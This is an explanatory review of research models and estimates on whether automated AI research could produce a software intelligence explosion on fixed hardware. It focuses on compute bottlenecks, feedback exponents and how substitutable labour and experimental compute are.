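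Losing one loop doesn't always end acceleration, because the effects of separate loops add. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. That result doesn't apply to a laboratory with fixed hardware, which can't use extra revenue to buy chips.

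Feedback loops can also run through other laboratories. In a simple two-laboratory version of Burtsev's model, suppose each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and gains from its rival add 0.4. Neither would accelerate alone, but the two would accelerate together because their combined number is 1.1. For a software intelligence explosion, "fixed hardware" may therefore have to mean the whole industry's hardware, and the relevant feedback may be stronger than any one company can measure.

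### Acceleration without divergence

In the Jones equation with constant exponents, a growth rate that rises with software always leads to divergence. Ord shows that this depends on the choice of formula. If

dS/dt = S × ln S

and S starts above 1, the growth rate is ln S, which rises forever. Yet S is finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential, faster than any exponential but without a vertical asymptote. Ord suggests that this could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. He considers the case narrow, since a little duplication of work or a gradual shortage of ideas would be enough to change the result.

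Time delays are a more general obstacle, because a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't make S infinite. Ord therefore argues that divergence requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. It does in Forethought's toy model, because each doubling takes less time than the last.

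Burtsev finds a related limit. If a development cycle has a fixed length, each cycle can multiply a small gain in capability by at most the reproduction number, however much research the laboratory does in that time. With a reproduction number of 1.25, as in the table's first row, the gain can grow by at most 25% per cycle.

Laboratories might avoid some of this delay by using software gains to shorten training. Forethought simulated training time halving whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Each halving requires one extra doubling of software, which makes the acceleration more gradual, but Forethought's main results barely changed. The simulation assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Ord's argument casts doubt on that assumption for the final stages of an explosion, but it is less demanding over the few years that Forethought simulated.

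Growth can also rise to a higher rate and stay there. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a case in which the ability to coordinate researchers improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. There would be no explosion, but software would have no maximum and its growth wouldn't slow.

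A figure such as 3.3 years is therefore best read as the time by which the model must have stopped describing reality. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, but he thinks such a model can still be useful because growth might follow it closely across a very large range of capabilities before levelling off.

### Physical limits on software

All of these curves must eventually level off. No program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top human expert, so the software level has some maximum for any given hardware. The claim that software has "no maximum" can only mean that research constraints don't stop its improvement before physical limits do.

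How soon such a limit matters depends on which factors keep growing. Suppose the limit is 100 billion times today's software level. In the worked example, software would reach it in about 3.3 years if both factors kept growing, nearly 800 years if taste stopped improving, and about 70 million years if experiments per chip stopped improving. The distance to the limit therefore matters mainly for how far an explosion could go. If a stopped factor has already prevented an explosion, software would take too long to reach the limit for it to make much difference.

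An acceleration would probably end before software reached its limit, since the last improvements should be especially hard to find. Forethought represents this by lowering the ratio λn/β by a constant amount each time software doubles, so that the ratio reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, the ratio starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the limit, and progress slows from then on. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification also ends before the limit, at the halfway point given his assumed difficulty curve and an initial reproduction number of 2.

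Forethought admits that its assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen while software is still far from the limit, or hold up until it is within a factor of ten of the limit. Even with a limit in the model, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

Published estimates of the distance are speculative. The same Forethought paper puts it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. It first compares AI training with human learning. If training such an AI takes 10^28 calculations and a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10^24, human learning is four orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought uses a range of two to six because both figures are uncertain.

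It then estimates how far human learning is from the best possible. Better-quality data might give a gain of 3 to 300 times, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100 times. The largest gain, 10 to 100,000 times, comes from the idea that the brain gets too little data for its size. Together with four smaller gains, these multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extreme and some gains might overlap.

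The argument about the brain's data relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for training language models efficiently that recommends about 20 pieces of text per model parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, which Forethought treats as parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 data points over 30 years, counting one per second. By this rule, a much smaller model trained on much more data could match the brain with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute. Forethought concedes that brains may follow a different rule. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), its research fellow James Tillman doubts the estimate, which implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

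Forethought's other estimates are similar. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives about 12 orders of magnitude for software, possibly more, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives about 13. Both add about 6 for better chip technology, but those gains are unavailable if hardware is fixed. Their agreement is only weak support because all three estimates come from one organisation. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the person who made the estimate accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations assume, and thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

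The maximum for a laboratory with today's chips could also be much lower than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capabilities, C, depend on algorithms, A, and training compute, T, as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capabilities stay at T² until the laboratory gets more compute. Algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones, and the formula exaggerates this pattern. However, researchers may have favoured algorithms that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work on the chips they have.

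## The argument that fixed compute caps the speed of research

The main reason to expect fixed hardware to prevent a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Careful planning can make experiments on the same chips more informative, but perhaps only up to a point. Beyond that point, adding AI researchers no longer increases research effort. Software still improves, but its growth rate falls.

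### A figure from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes this argument in economic terms. Epoch AI had earlier judged an explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to research. But research also needs data from experiments, and Epoch AI expects effort and experiments to be complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. If they are, ρ is below 0 in the CES function, and a fixed stock of compute caps the speed of research.

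The level of the cap depends on ρ, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. As a guide, it cites the economists Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. At that elasticity, if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, manufacturers use about 7% more equipment per worker. The corresponding ρ is −0.43, which Epoch AI concludes is low enough to stop an explosion before software becomes ten times as efficient.

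Epoch AI doesn't show the calculation, and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks, wasn't sure where the figure came from. But the Jones equation gives a similar answer. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by 0.5% at first, but by only 0.28% once labour has grown tenfold. Progress accelerates only while this percentage, the feedback exponent n, is greater than β/λ. So if AI labour grows in proportion to the software level, acceleration ends before software has improved tenfold unless λ/β exceeds about 3.5. Forethought's median guesses of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give a ratio of only 2.4, so acceleration would end when software was about 2.3 times as good as at the start.

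Epoch AI also points out that researchers have already automated much of their work with programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, and that the gains were modest rather than explosive, as one would expect if the remaining tasks held research back. This observation is now dated, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Anthropic's hardware probably wasn't fixed during that period.

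Epoch AI concedes that its evidence is low-quality and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research. It concludes that an explosion should be considered unlikely until someone shows that AI research differs from the rest of the economy in this respect.

### The maximum speed-up

Davidson converted the estimates into a maximum speed to make them easier to judge. The CES function determines how many times faster a laboratory's software could improve if the laboratory had unlimited AI researchers, however clever and fast, but no more chips than today. The last column of the table gives Forethought's figures, which assume α = 0.5, and the other columns follow from the same formula.

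| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | About 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | About 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed of research between about 2 and 100 times today's. These speeds don't account for improvements getting harder to find, so the sceptic's case is stronger than the last column suggests.

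### Why AI research might differ from manufacturing

Davidson doubts that we can learn much about AI research from these estimates, partly because they come from messy data that cover a narrow range of labour-to-capital ratios. An explosion would change the ratio by several factors of ten. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and as far as Davidson knows, economists use it mainly because it is mathematically convenient.

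Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson takes his explanation from Charles Jones. If a factory doubles its workers but not its machines, the new workers at first get in each other's way. Over time the factory adopts methods that suit its new mix of workers and machines, and extra labour becomes more useful. In Jones's model, ρ is 0 in the long run, so the ceiling disappears. AI research might follow the same pattern, and Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise it in days or weeks instead of years. In an extreme case, which he credits to Greenblatt, they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no chips for experiments, though he accepts that this isn't practical. Quick reorganisation is also difficult because the laboratory may have to run experiments to find out which new research methods work.

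Another gap is that manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. An intelligence explosion would do all of these, and ability matters more in research than in most work. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster. If they are right, this change alone would produce the maximum speed-up possible at ρ = −0.4, and AI researchers could presumably become better than the best human. But the answers are guesses, and a company's best researchers may owe some of their results to having more compute than their colleagues.

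Davidson also questions the assumption that research is limited by its weakest input. Laboratories can improve AI in several ways, such as better scaffolding, better training data or small experiments whose results carry over to large models. Fixed compute prevents an explosion only if it holds back all of these, since a laboratory can concentrate on whichever needs the least compute. He adds that better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would let laboratories run more experiments on the same chips.

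Davidson's own estimate of ρ, between −0.2 and 0, relies mostly on his judgment about the maximum speed. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant labour could optimise every part of the software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has much less room for such gains. However, with α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 implies a maximum of about 30, so his range restates his view of the maximum speed instead of supporting it. Davidson recognises that a sceptic could accept a low maximum, and thinks this position is worth exploring.

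### Davidson's forecast

Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks probably won't stop an explosion early on but could well do so after software has improved by a few factors of ten. He says that the choice of ρ within his range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner in the table, where research with 1,000 times the labour is already three times faster at ρ = 0 than at ρ = −0.2.

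Acceleration can end early even when the maximum speed of research is high. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and ρ = −0.2, it would end when software was about 5.4 times as good as at the start, long before research approached its maximum of 32 times today's speed. For acceleration to last much longer, better software would have to do more than supply labour, for example by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

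Davidson very tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year, without more hardware. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated, such a rise takes a little over eight years, so an explosion requires progress to average more than eight times today's speed over a year. A maximum speed-up of 6 times rules that out, while a maximum of 32 times allows it if improvements don't get harder too quickly. Davidson isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree in their overall conclusion, since 10–40% is also compatible with calling an explosion unlikely.

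Forethought's earlier report on a software intelligence explosion, which Davidson co-wrote, named fixed compute as one of two main obstacles, along with the months needed to train each new generation. Davidson says the report assumed ρ = 0, which he now thinks is probably a little too high. He thinks that if ρ were 0, the returns to software research would be comfortably high enough for an explosion.

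In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate from laboratories' spending that a 1% rise in experimental compute raises research effort by about 0.67%. In a Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns to scale, a 1% rise in labour then raises it by only about 0.33%, so fixing compute cuts the strength of the feedback to a third. Fixed compute only limits efficiency in this case, but that is enough to bring all their central estimates below the threshold for an explosion.

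### Greenblatt's objection

In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that history contradicts a low ρ. He estimated that since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight factors of ten, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown by only three or four. Labour may have grown by only two factors of ten after adjusting for the researchers' quality and the difficulty of working in parallel.

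If inputs are poor substitutes for each other, such a large change in their ratio should make adding more of one nearly useless. Suppose that labour and compute are in balance today, that ρ is −0.4, and that compute has grown 100,000 times more than labour since 2012. The CES function then implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have made progress less than 1% faster. At ρ = −0.2, the gain would have been about 6%. Greenblatt doubts that extra researchers would have helped so little.

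Suppose the inputs were instead in balance when laboratories had a hundredth of today's compute and the same labour. Labour would now be the scarce input, and with ρ still at −0.4, the maximum would be about 140 times today's speed instead of 6. Whether the maximum is low therefore depends on how scarce compute is relative to labour today, as well as on ρ. Greenblatt objects that the argument assumes a convenient answer, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence for the inputs to be in balance now when compute has grown so much faster than labour.

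He illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the only researcher is Bob, who has all of today's compute. Bob is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times slower. He could reason that because ρ is about −0.4, even billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times faster. He would be wrong, because real laboratories make progress far more than a few times faster than he would. In the other world, AI companies have their present staff, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. The staff could reason that modern chips would make their work only a few times faster, which is equally absurd.

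Davidson replies that nobody in those worlds could make the argument honestly. Bob couldn't use the compute he already had, so his employer would pay almost nothing for more. Researchers with only an abacus would be worth almost nothing to an employer. Today's laboratories pay good researchers high salaries, and those researchers ask for more compute. Both inputs therefore seem valuable, which is why Davidson sets α at 0.5.

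This reply depends on evidence about what AI companies are willing to pay, and other participants questioned that evidence. Famous researchers may attract investors, and a small lead over competitors can be very profitable, so a company might pay researchers well even if they barely speed up research. One participant later noted that pay had risen to within a factor of ten of spending on compute, at least at Meta. That supports the view that labour is still valuable, but not that labour and compute contribute equally.

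Greenblatt's other example is harder to answer. He imagines an AI company with the same resources as OpenAI, but staffed by aliens whose brains work ten times more slowly than ours and whose best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. He argues that, by symmetry, a company whose employees were ten times faster than humans, and all as good as the best human, should progress perhaps ten times faster. It would be surprising if the gains from better labour stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff.

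A low-substitution CES function doesn't have this symmetry. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, cutting labour to a thirtieth slows research about ninefold, while multiplying it by thirty makes research only about three times faster. A sceptic can therefore agree that the alien company would be very slow. But the asymmetry appears only because today's laboratories are placed at the point in the formula where labour starts to matter less, and the aliens could justify putting their own company there equally well.

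### Changes in relative prices

One participant replied to Greenblatt that the price of compute relative to labour has also changed by many orders of magnitude. Chips became much cheaper while wages rose, so laboratories would have bought far more compute per researcher unless the two inputs were perfect complements. The change in the ratio of compute to labour is therefore informative only when compared with the change in their relative price.

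If this reply is right and σ is 0.7, then when compute becomes 1,000 times cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory will use only about 126 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute relative to wages will fall to about an eighth of what it was. Greenblatt points out that AI companies don't seem to be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. The reply therefore shows how to measure substitution, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* later tried to do, but the obvious evidence from budgets is against a low σ.

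A defender can also deny that labour fell so far behind. Better tools have made each researcher more productive, so effective labour may have grown much faster than the number of staff. But to close the whole gap, tools would need to have made each researcher roughly 10,000 to a million times more productive since 2012.

### Near-frontier experiments as the fixed input

Davidson accepted that Greenblatt's objection counts against a CES function with labour and raw compute as its inputs, and said it pushed him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he thinks it has less force if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as those that use 1% of the compute of the largest training run. If a laboratory has total compute C_t and its largest training run takes C_f, the number it can run is

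E = 100 × C_t / C_f

A laboratory with five times the compute of its largest run can do 500 experiments that each use 1% of that run's compute. If its total compute and its largest run both grow a thousandfold, it can still do only 500 experiments at 1% of the largest run's compute.

Davidson guesses that this number fell slightly over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than laboratories' total compute. He estimates that effective labour grew perhaps tenfold. If the inputs were in balance a decade ago, a tenfold change would leave both useful today even at ρ = −0.4. This version also explains the budgets, since a laboratory has to keep buying more compute to stop E from falling.

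This reply depends on a strong claim about scale, that researchers learn little that matters from experiments far smaller than the largest models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* provides some evidence for this claim, suggesting that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scales. Laboratories might still learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. In his original paper, Davidson also argued that if near-frontier experiments limited progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly as these experiments became rarer. But the growing number of researchers may have made up for the loss.

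If near-frontier experiments and labour are strong complements, the alien company has so little labour that more compute would hardly help it. Davidson thinks this implication is probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, because the aliens could surely use more compute, for instance to search automatically through many model architectures or run every experiment at large scale. Evolution produced intelligence through a great deal of trial and error, with almost no thought. A defender would have to insist that extra compute is useless to the aliens, which Davidson considers implausible but not impossible.

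### A levelling-off that applies only to labour

Greenblatt himself suggested how the maximum could be low despite his objection. More compute might always speed up research, while the contribution of labour levels off at a point that hardly depends on the amount of compute. This could happen if laboratories used extra compute to run larger experiments, which need no more staff than smaller ones, and if there were a limit to how well anyone could design them. Compute could then have grown by eight orders of magnitude without making labour the bottleneck.

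In this model, if a laboratory keeps increasing labour and compute in equal proportion, further labour eventually becomes worthless. Greenblatt found this somewhat wild, but Davidson didn't, because a laboratory with more compute also trains larger models and may have nothing to learn from small experiments, no matter how many researchers it has to run them. Neither explains why the benefit of labour should level off just above the present human level, so anyone who uses this model to argue for a low maximum still has to accept that coincidence.

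Davidson considered a related model in which experiments have to follow one another and each takes a minimum amount of time. He represented weekly progress by

log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

where L is labour. Strictly speaking, this formula has no ceiling. But if the term L^0.5 × E^0.5 stands at 1,000 today, it would have to reach about 10^33 to make progress ten times faster, so in practice labour is capped. Davidson rejects the model because it would make large increases in research pointless in other sciences too, which he says has never happened. The number 1,000 also has to be chosen so that labour helps a great deal up to today's level and very little beyond it. He still expects some delay from experiments that can't run in parallel, and Greenblatt's history of compute and labour is no evidence against such a delay.

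### Interviews with AI researchers

The best-known direct evidence about the maximum speed of research comes from Forethought's five interviews in March 2024 about a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks and told them to assume that the digital copies providing this labour were no more skilled than the staff they replaced. The researchers first estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and then how long 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress would take.

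Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. The most cautious researcher expected three years of progress to take two years, and thirty years of progress to take ten. The most optimistic expected sixty years of progress in three years. The other estimates fell between these, but the researchers disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One thought that three years of progress would take less than four months but ten years of progress would take three or four years, which suggests that the easy gains would run out. Another expected a larger speed-up over ten years of progress than over three.

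The researchers disagreed most about how much more a laboratory could learn from its existing compute. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments use little compute, and the main constraint is often the time needed to code them, so abundant labour would allow many more. But one researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another thought that good researchers already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow.

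The interviews don't determine the value of ρ. With α = 0.5 and 900 times the labour, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to ρ = −1 and a speed-up of 20 to about −0.07. This range includes both the manufacturing estimate and most of Davidson's preferred values. In the scenario, compute for experiments and training also kept growing at its recent rate, and the AI workers had separate compute. The interviewees might have given lower estimates if the hardware had been fixed, and higher ones if the AI researchers had been smarter. Forethought notes that its interviewees probably represent people who expect fairly fast AI progress.

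Ho and Whitfill propose measuring directly how much compute limits research, by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They also suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Few organisations could do the second test properly, because it requires enough compute to train a frontier model.

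## Whether better software stretches a fixed stock of compute

Those who argue for a cap assume that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Davidson argues in Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If so, the same chips can run more experiments as software improves. Sceptics reply that only near-frontier experiments matter.

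### If software multiplies only labour

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out when an explosion is possible by putting a CES function into the Jones equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute available for experiments and L is cognitive labour. F is a CES function with constant returns to scale. Whitfill and Wu suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher, and that running one takes c units of compute with today's software. If the laboratory has H human researchers and M units of compute for running AI researchers, its labour is

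L = H + S × M / c

With hardware fixed, K and M never change. As software improves, the human term becomes negligible and labour grows in proportion to S.

If σ is below 1 (ρ below 0), research effort can't exceed α^(1/ρ) × K, where α is the weight on compute. The growth rate of software therefore can't exceed a constant times S^(−β). For growth to keep accelerating, β has to be negative (φ above 1 in Whitfill and Wu's notation), meaning that each percentage gain in software makes the next one easier. But then a constant team of human researchers would produce an explosion even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

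An explosion requires λn > β, where research effort rises as labour to the power n. At σ = 1, n is 1 − α, so the condition is λ(1 − α) > β. If σ is above 1, effort eventually rises in proportion to labour, so n is 1 and the condition is λ > β.

These conditions describe what happens in the limit. At σ = 0.99 and equal weights, permanent acceleration is impossible in the model, but the ceiling on research effort is about 10^30 times today's level. Research would run into physical limits long before it reached that ceiling, so a σ slightly below 1 gives little reassurance to anyone worried about an explosion.

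### If software also makes experiments cheaper

Davidson's reply is that software multiplies both inputs. If one measures M by the number of AI researchers it can run today, and ignores the humans, the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × F(S × K, S × M)^λ

Because F has constant returns to scale, multiplying both inputs by S multiplies research effort by S. The growth rate of software is then

(dS/dt) / S = S^(λ−β) × F(K, M)^λ

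The last term is constant. Growth accelerates if λ > β, which at λ = 1 means β < 1, or equivalently φ > 0. The elasticity of substitution now affects only how fast an explosion starts, not whether it happens.

Software growth depends heavily on whether better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. This example uses λ = 1, β = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, with equal weights and equal starting inputs. If only labour grows, then by the time software is 100 times as good, research effort has risen about 3.9-fold and software is growing at 39% of its original rate. If the compute needed per experiment also falls 100-fold, research effort has risen 100-fold and software is growing at ten times its original rate.

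Whitfill and Wu accepted the point but noted that it assumes the same software gains apply to both inputs. Experiments mostly consist of training models, while AI researchers mostly use compute to run them. The compute needed for each need not fall at the same rate, so Davidson expects the two to follow different curves. They might still stay close, partly because researchers may increasingly use experiments to produce data, which also requires running models.

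Whitfill worked out what happens if each kind of efficiency has its own β. If σ is below 1 and humans alone could not cause an explosion, an explosion requires λ to exceed both values of β. Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5 for the efficiency of AI researchers and β = 1.2 for the efficiency of experiments. AI researchers would meet the condition, but the efficiency of experiments would improve too slowly, and growth would eventually slow for both. If the efficiency of experiments stopped improving altogether, research effort would again have a ceiling.

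### Near-frontier experiments

The sceptic can grant that software makes any given experiment cheaper, and deny that this increases the number of useful ones. As models improve, researchers may have to test ideas on better models too. Whitfill and Wu represent this by replacing K with the number of near-frontier experiments, using a general factor x where Davidson's formula has 100:

E = x × K / K_f

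K_f is the compute used by the largest training run. The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment using a thousandth of K_f is informative enough, x is 1,000.

A software improvement multiplies what the laboratory gets from compute by S, both in its experiments and in its largest training run. The effective number of near-frontier experiments is x × (S × K) / (S × K_f), and S cancels. An experiment that uses 1% of the largest run takes as many chip-hours as before, although it trains a better model. E therefore stays fixed on fixed hardware, and if σ is below 1, an explosion again requires a negative β.

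Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept this reasoning but call the overall evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude from the limited data that an explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they think it is unclear whether experiments' compute needs grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research might improve their extrapolation methods.

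Better extrapolation would raise x. Whitfill and Wu point out that the value of a constant x does not affect the conditions for an explosion. But suppose AI researchers become better at extrapolating, so that x rises as S^m, with m between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, near-frontier experiments eventually limit research, and effort rises as S^m. An explosion then requires λm > β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, m has to exceed 0.5, so each hundredfold improvement in software would have to let researchers learn as much from experiments more than ten times smaller relative to the largest run.

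Nobody has measured m. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but predicting how one training method scales is easier than deciding which of a hundred untested methods will be best at full size. The ratio also can't improve forever, since at some point an experiment would be too small to train a working model.

### Keeping the frontier fixed

Whitfill and Wu suggested that a laboratory might "freeze" the frontier by choosing a level of capability and using each software gain to reach that level with less compute, instead of training better models. Davidson agreed that this would work, at least for a while.

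Suppose a laboratory has 5 million chip-hours a month for experiments and its largest training run takes 1 million. An experiment at 1% of that size takes 10,000 chip-hours, so the laboratory can run 500 a month. Suppose better software then cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability to a tenth. If the laboratory still spends 1 million chip-hours on its largest run, an experiment at 1% of that size still takes 10,000, and it can still run only 500. If it instead keeps its largest model at the present level of capability, training that model takes 100,000 chip-hours and an experiment takes 1,000, so it can run 5,000 a month.

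In the model, this restores Davidson's condition, λ > β, if better software reduces the compute per AI researcher at the same rate. The laboratory would get a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, each about as capable as today's. Davidson suggests it could then use them to develop superintelligence, or apply its very efficient algorithms to much larger training runs.

That last step brings back the original problem, because after a thousandfold improvement, a full-sized run would use about a thousand times as much effective compute as any model the researchers had been studying. They would have to extrapolate from those models at the stage when they most needed near-frontier experiments.

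The quality of the researchers might also limit progress. Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. A laboratory that keeps capability fixed gives up the gains from smarter researchers, which were one of Davidson's reasons for doubting estimates from manufacturing. Training a model to any given level must also take some minimum amount of compute, so this kind of progress ends even if much better models remain possible.

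An explosion in efficiency would still matter a great deal, because a laboratory could run thousands of times as many expert-level AI workers on the same chips. But it is different from a rapid rise in what the best system can do.

### What laboratories' spending suggests about σ

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from how laboratories' compute per employee changed with relative prices. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the model gives

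ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of compute, and H is the number of employees. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, the laboratory uses about 5 times as much compute per employee at σ = 0.7 and about 380 times at σ = 2.58.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gives only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu measured labour using headcount estimates from the business database PitchBook, which don't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. They took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental cost of the chips each laboratory had probably used.

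They had no direct data on experimental compute, so they added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for each laboratory's notable models and divided the total by three. The ratio came from a news report that put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and they applied it to every laboratory in every year.

The first version of the model uses raw compute. In the second, a near-frontier experiment needs more compute as the largest training run grows, so the regression also controls for training compute. The table shows the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

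| Data or method | σ for labour and raw compute | σ for labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour doesn't help without more near-frontier experiments.

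The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Laboratories greatly increased their compute per employee, as one would expect if compute readily replaces labour. But they also kept paying for near-frontier experiments as their price rose, which suggests they had no good substitute.

The second result is weaker than its small standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute at a third of training compute, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on how headcount varied with wages and the price of compute.

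The first result depends on ignoring the point Davidson raised. If better software makes experiments cheaper, the price of compute has fallen faster than chip prices. Whitfill and Wu recalculated σ assuming that software efficiency doubles every eight months, and got 0.89 (the last row of the table). They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main estimate, but it is below the threshold of 1, unlike the main estimate, though only by about one standard error. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a maximum speed of roughly 300 times today's. Davidson's argument therefore lowers the estimate of σ, but it also makes σ matter less, because both inputs would grow with software.

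In an earlier version of the study, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier model if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate so much. They acknowledged that this argument was far from conclusive, since adding a control can increase the bias when both models are wrong.

One reader calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in 2024, when the real figure was at least $1 billion. They replied that such an error doesn't bias σ in the first version if it is unrelated to relative prices, but said it should make people less certain of the results. The study also treats all labour as the same, so it can't show whether smarter or faster researchers could replace compute when more researchers can't.

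### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Fixed hardware could slow progress even if researchers could identify every good idea from small experiments. Some algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so a laboratory gets their full benefit only when it scales up.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) classified past algorithmic advances by whether they help at small scale. His team added three common techniques that do to a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and together these reduced the compute needed for a given performance about 3.5-fold. Published estimates for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, suggest a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to advances that need large amounts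 of compute, and says researchers needed that compute to develop and validate them.

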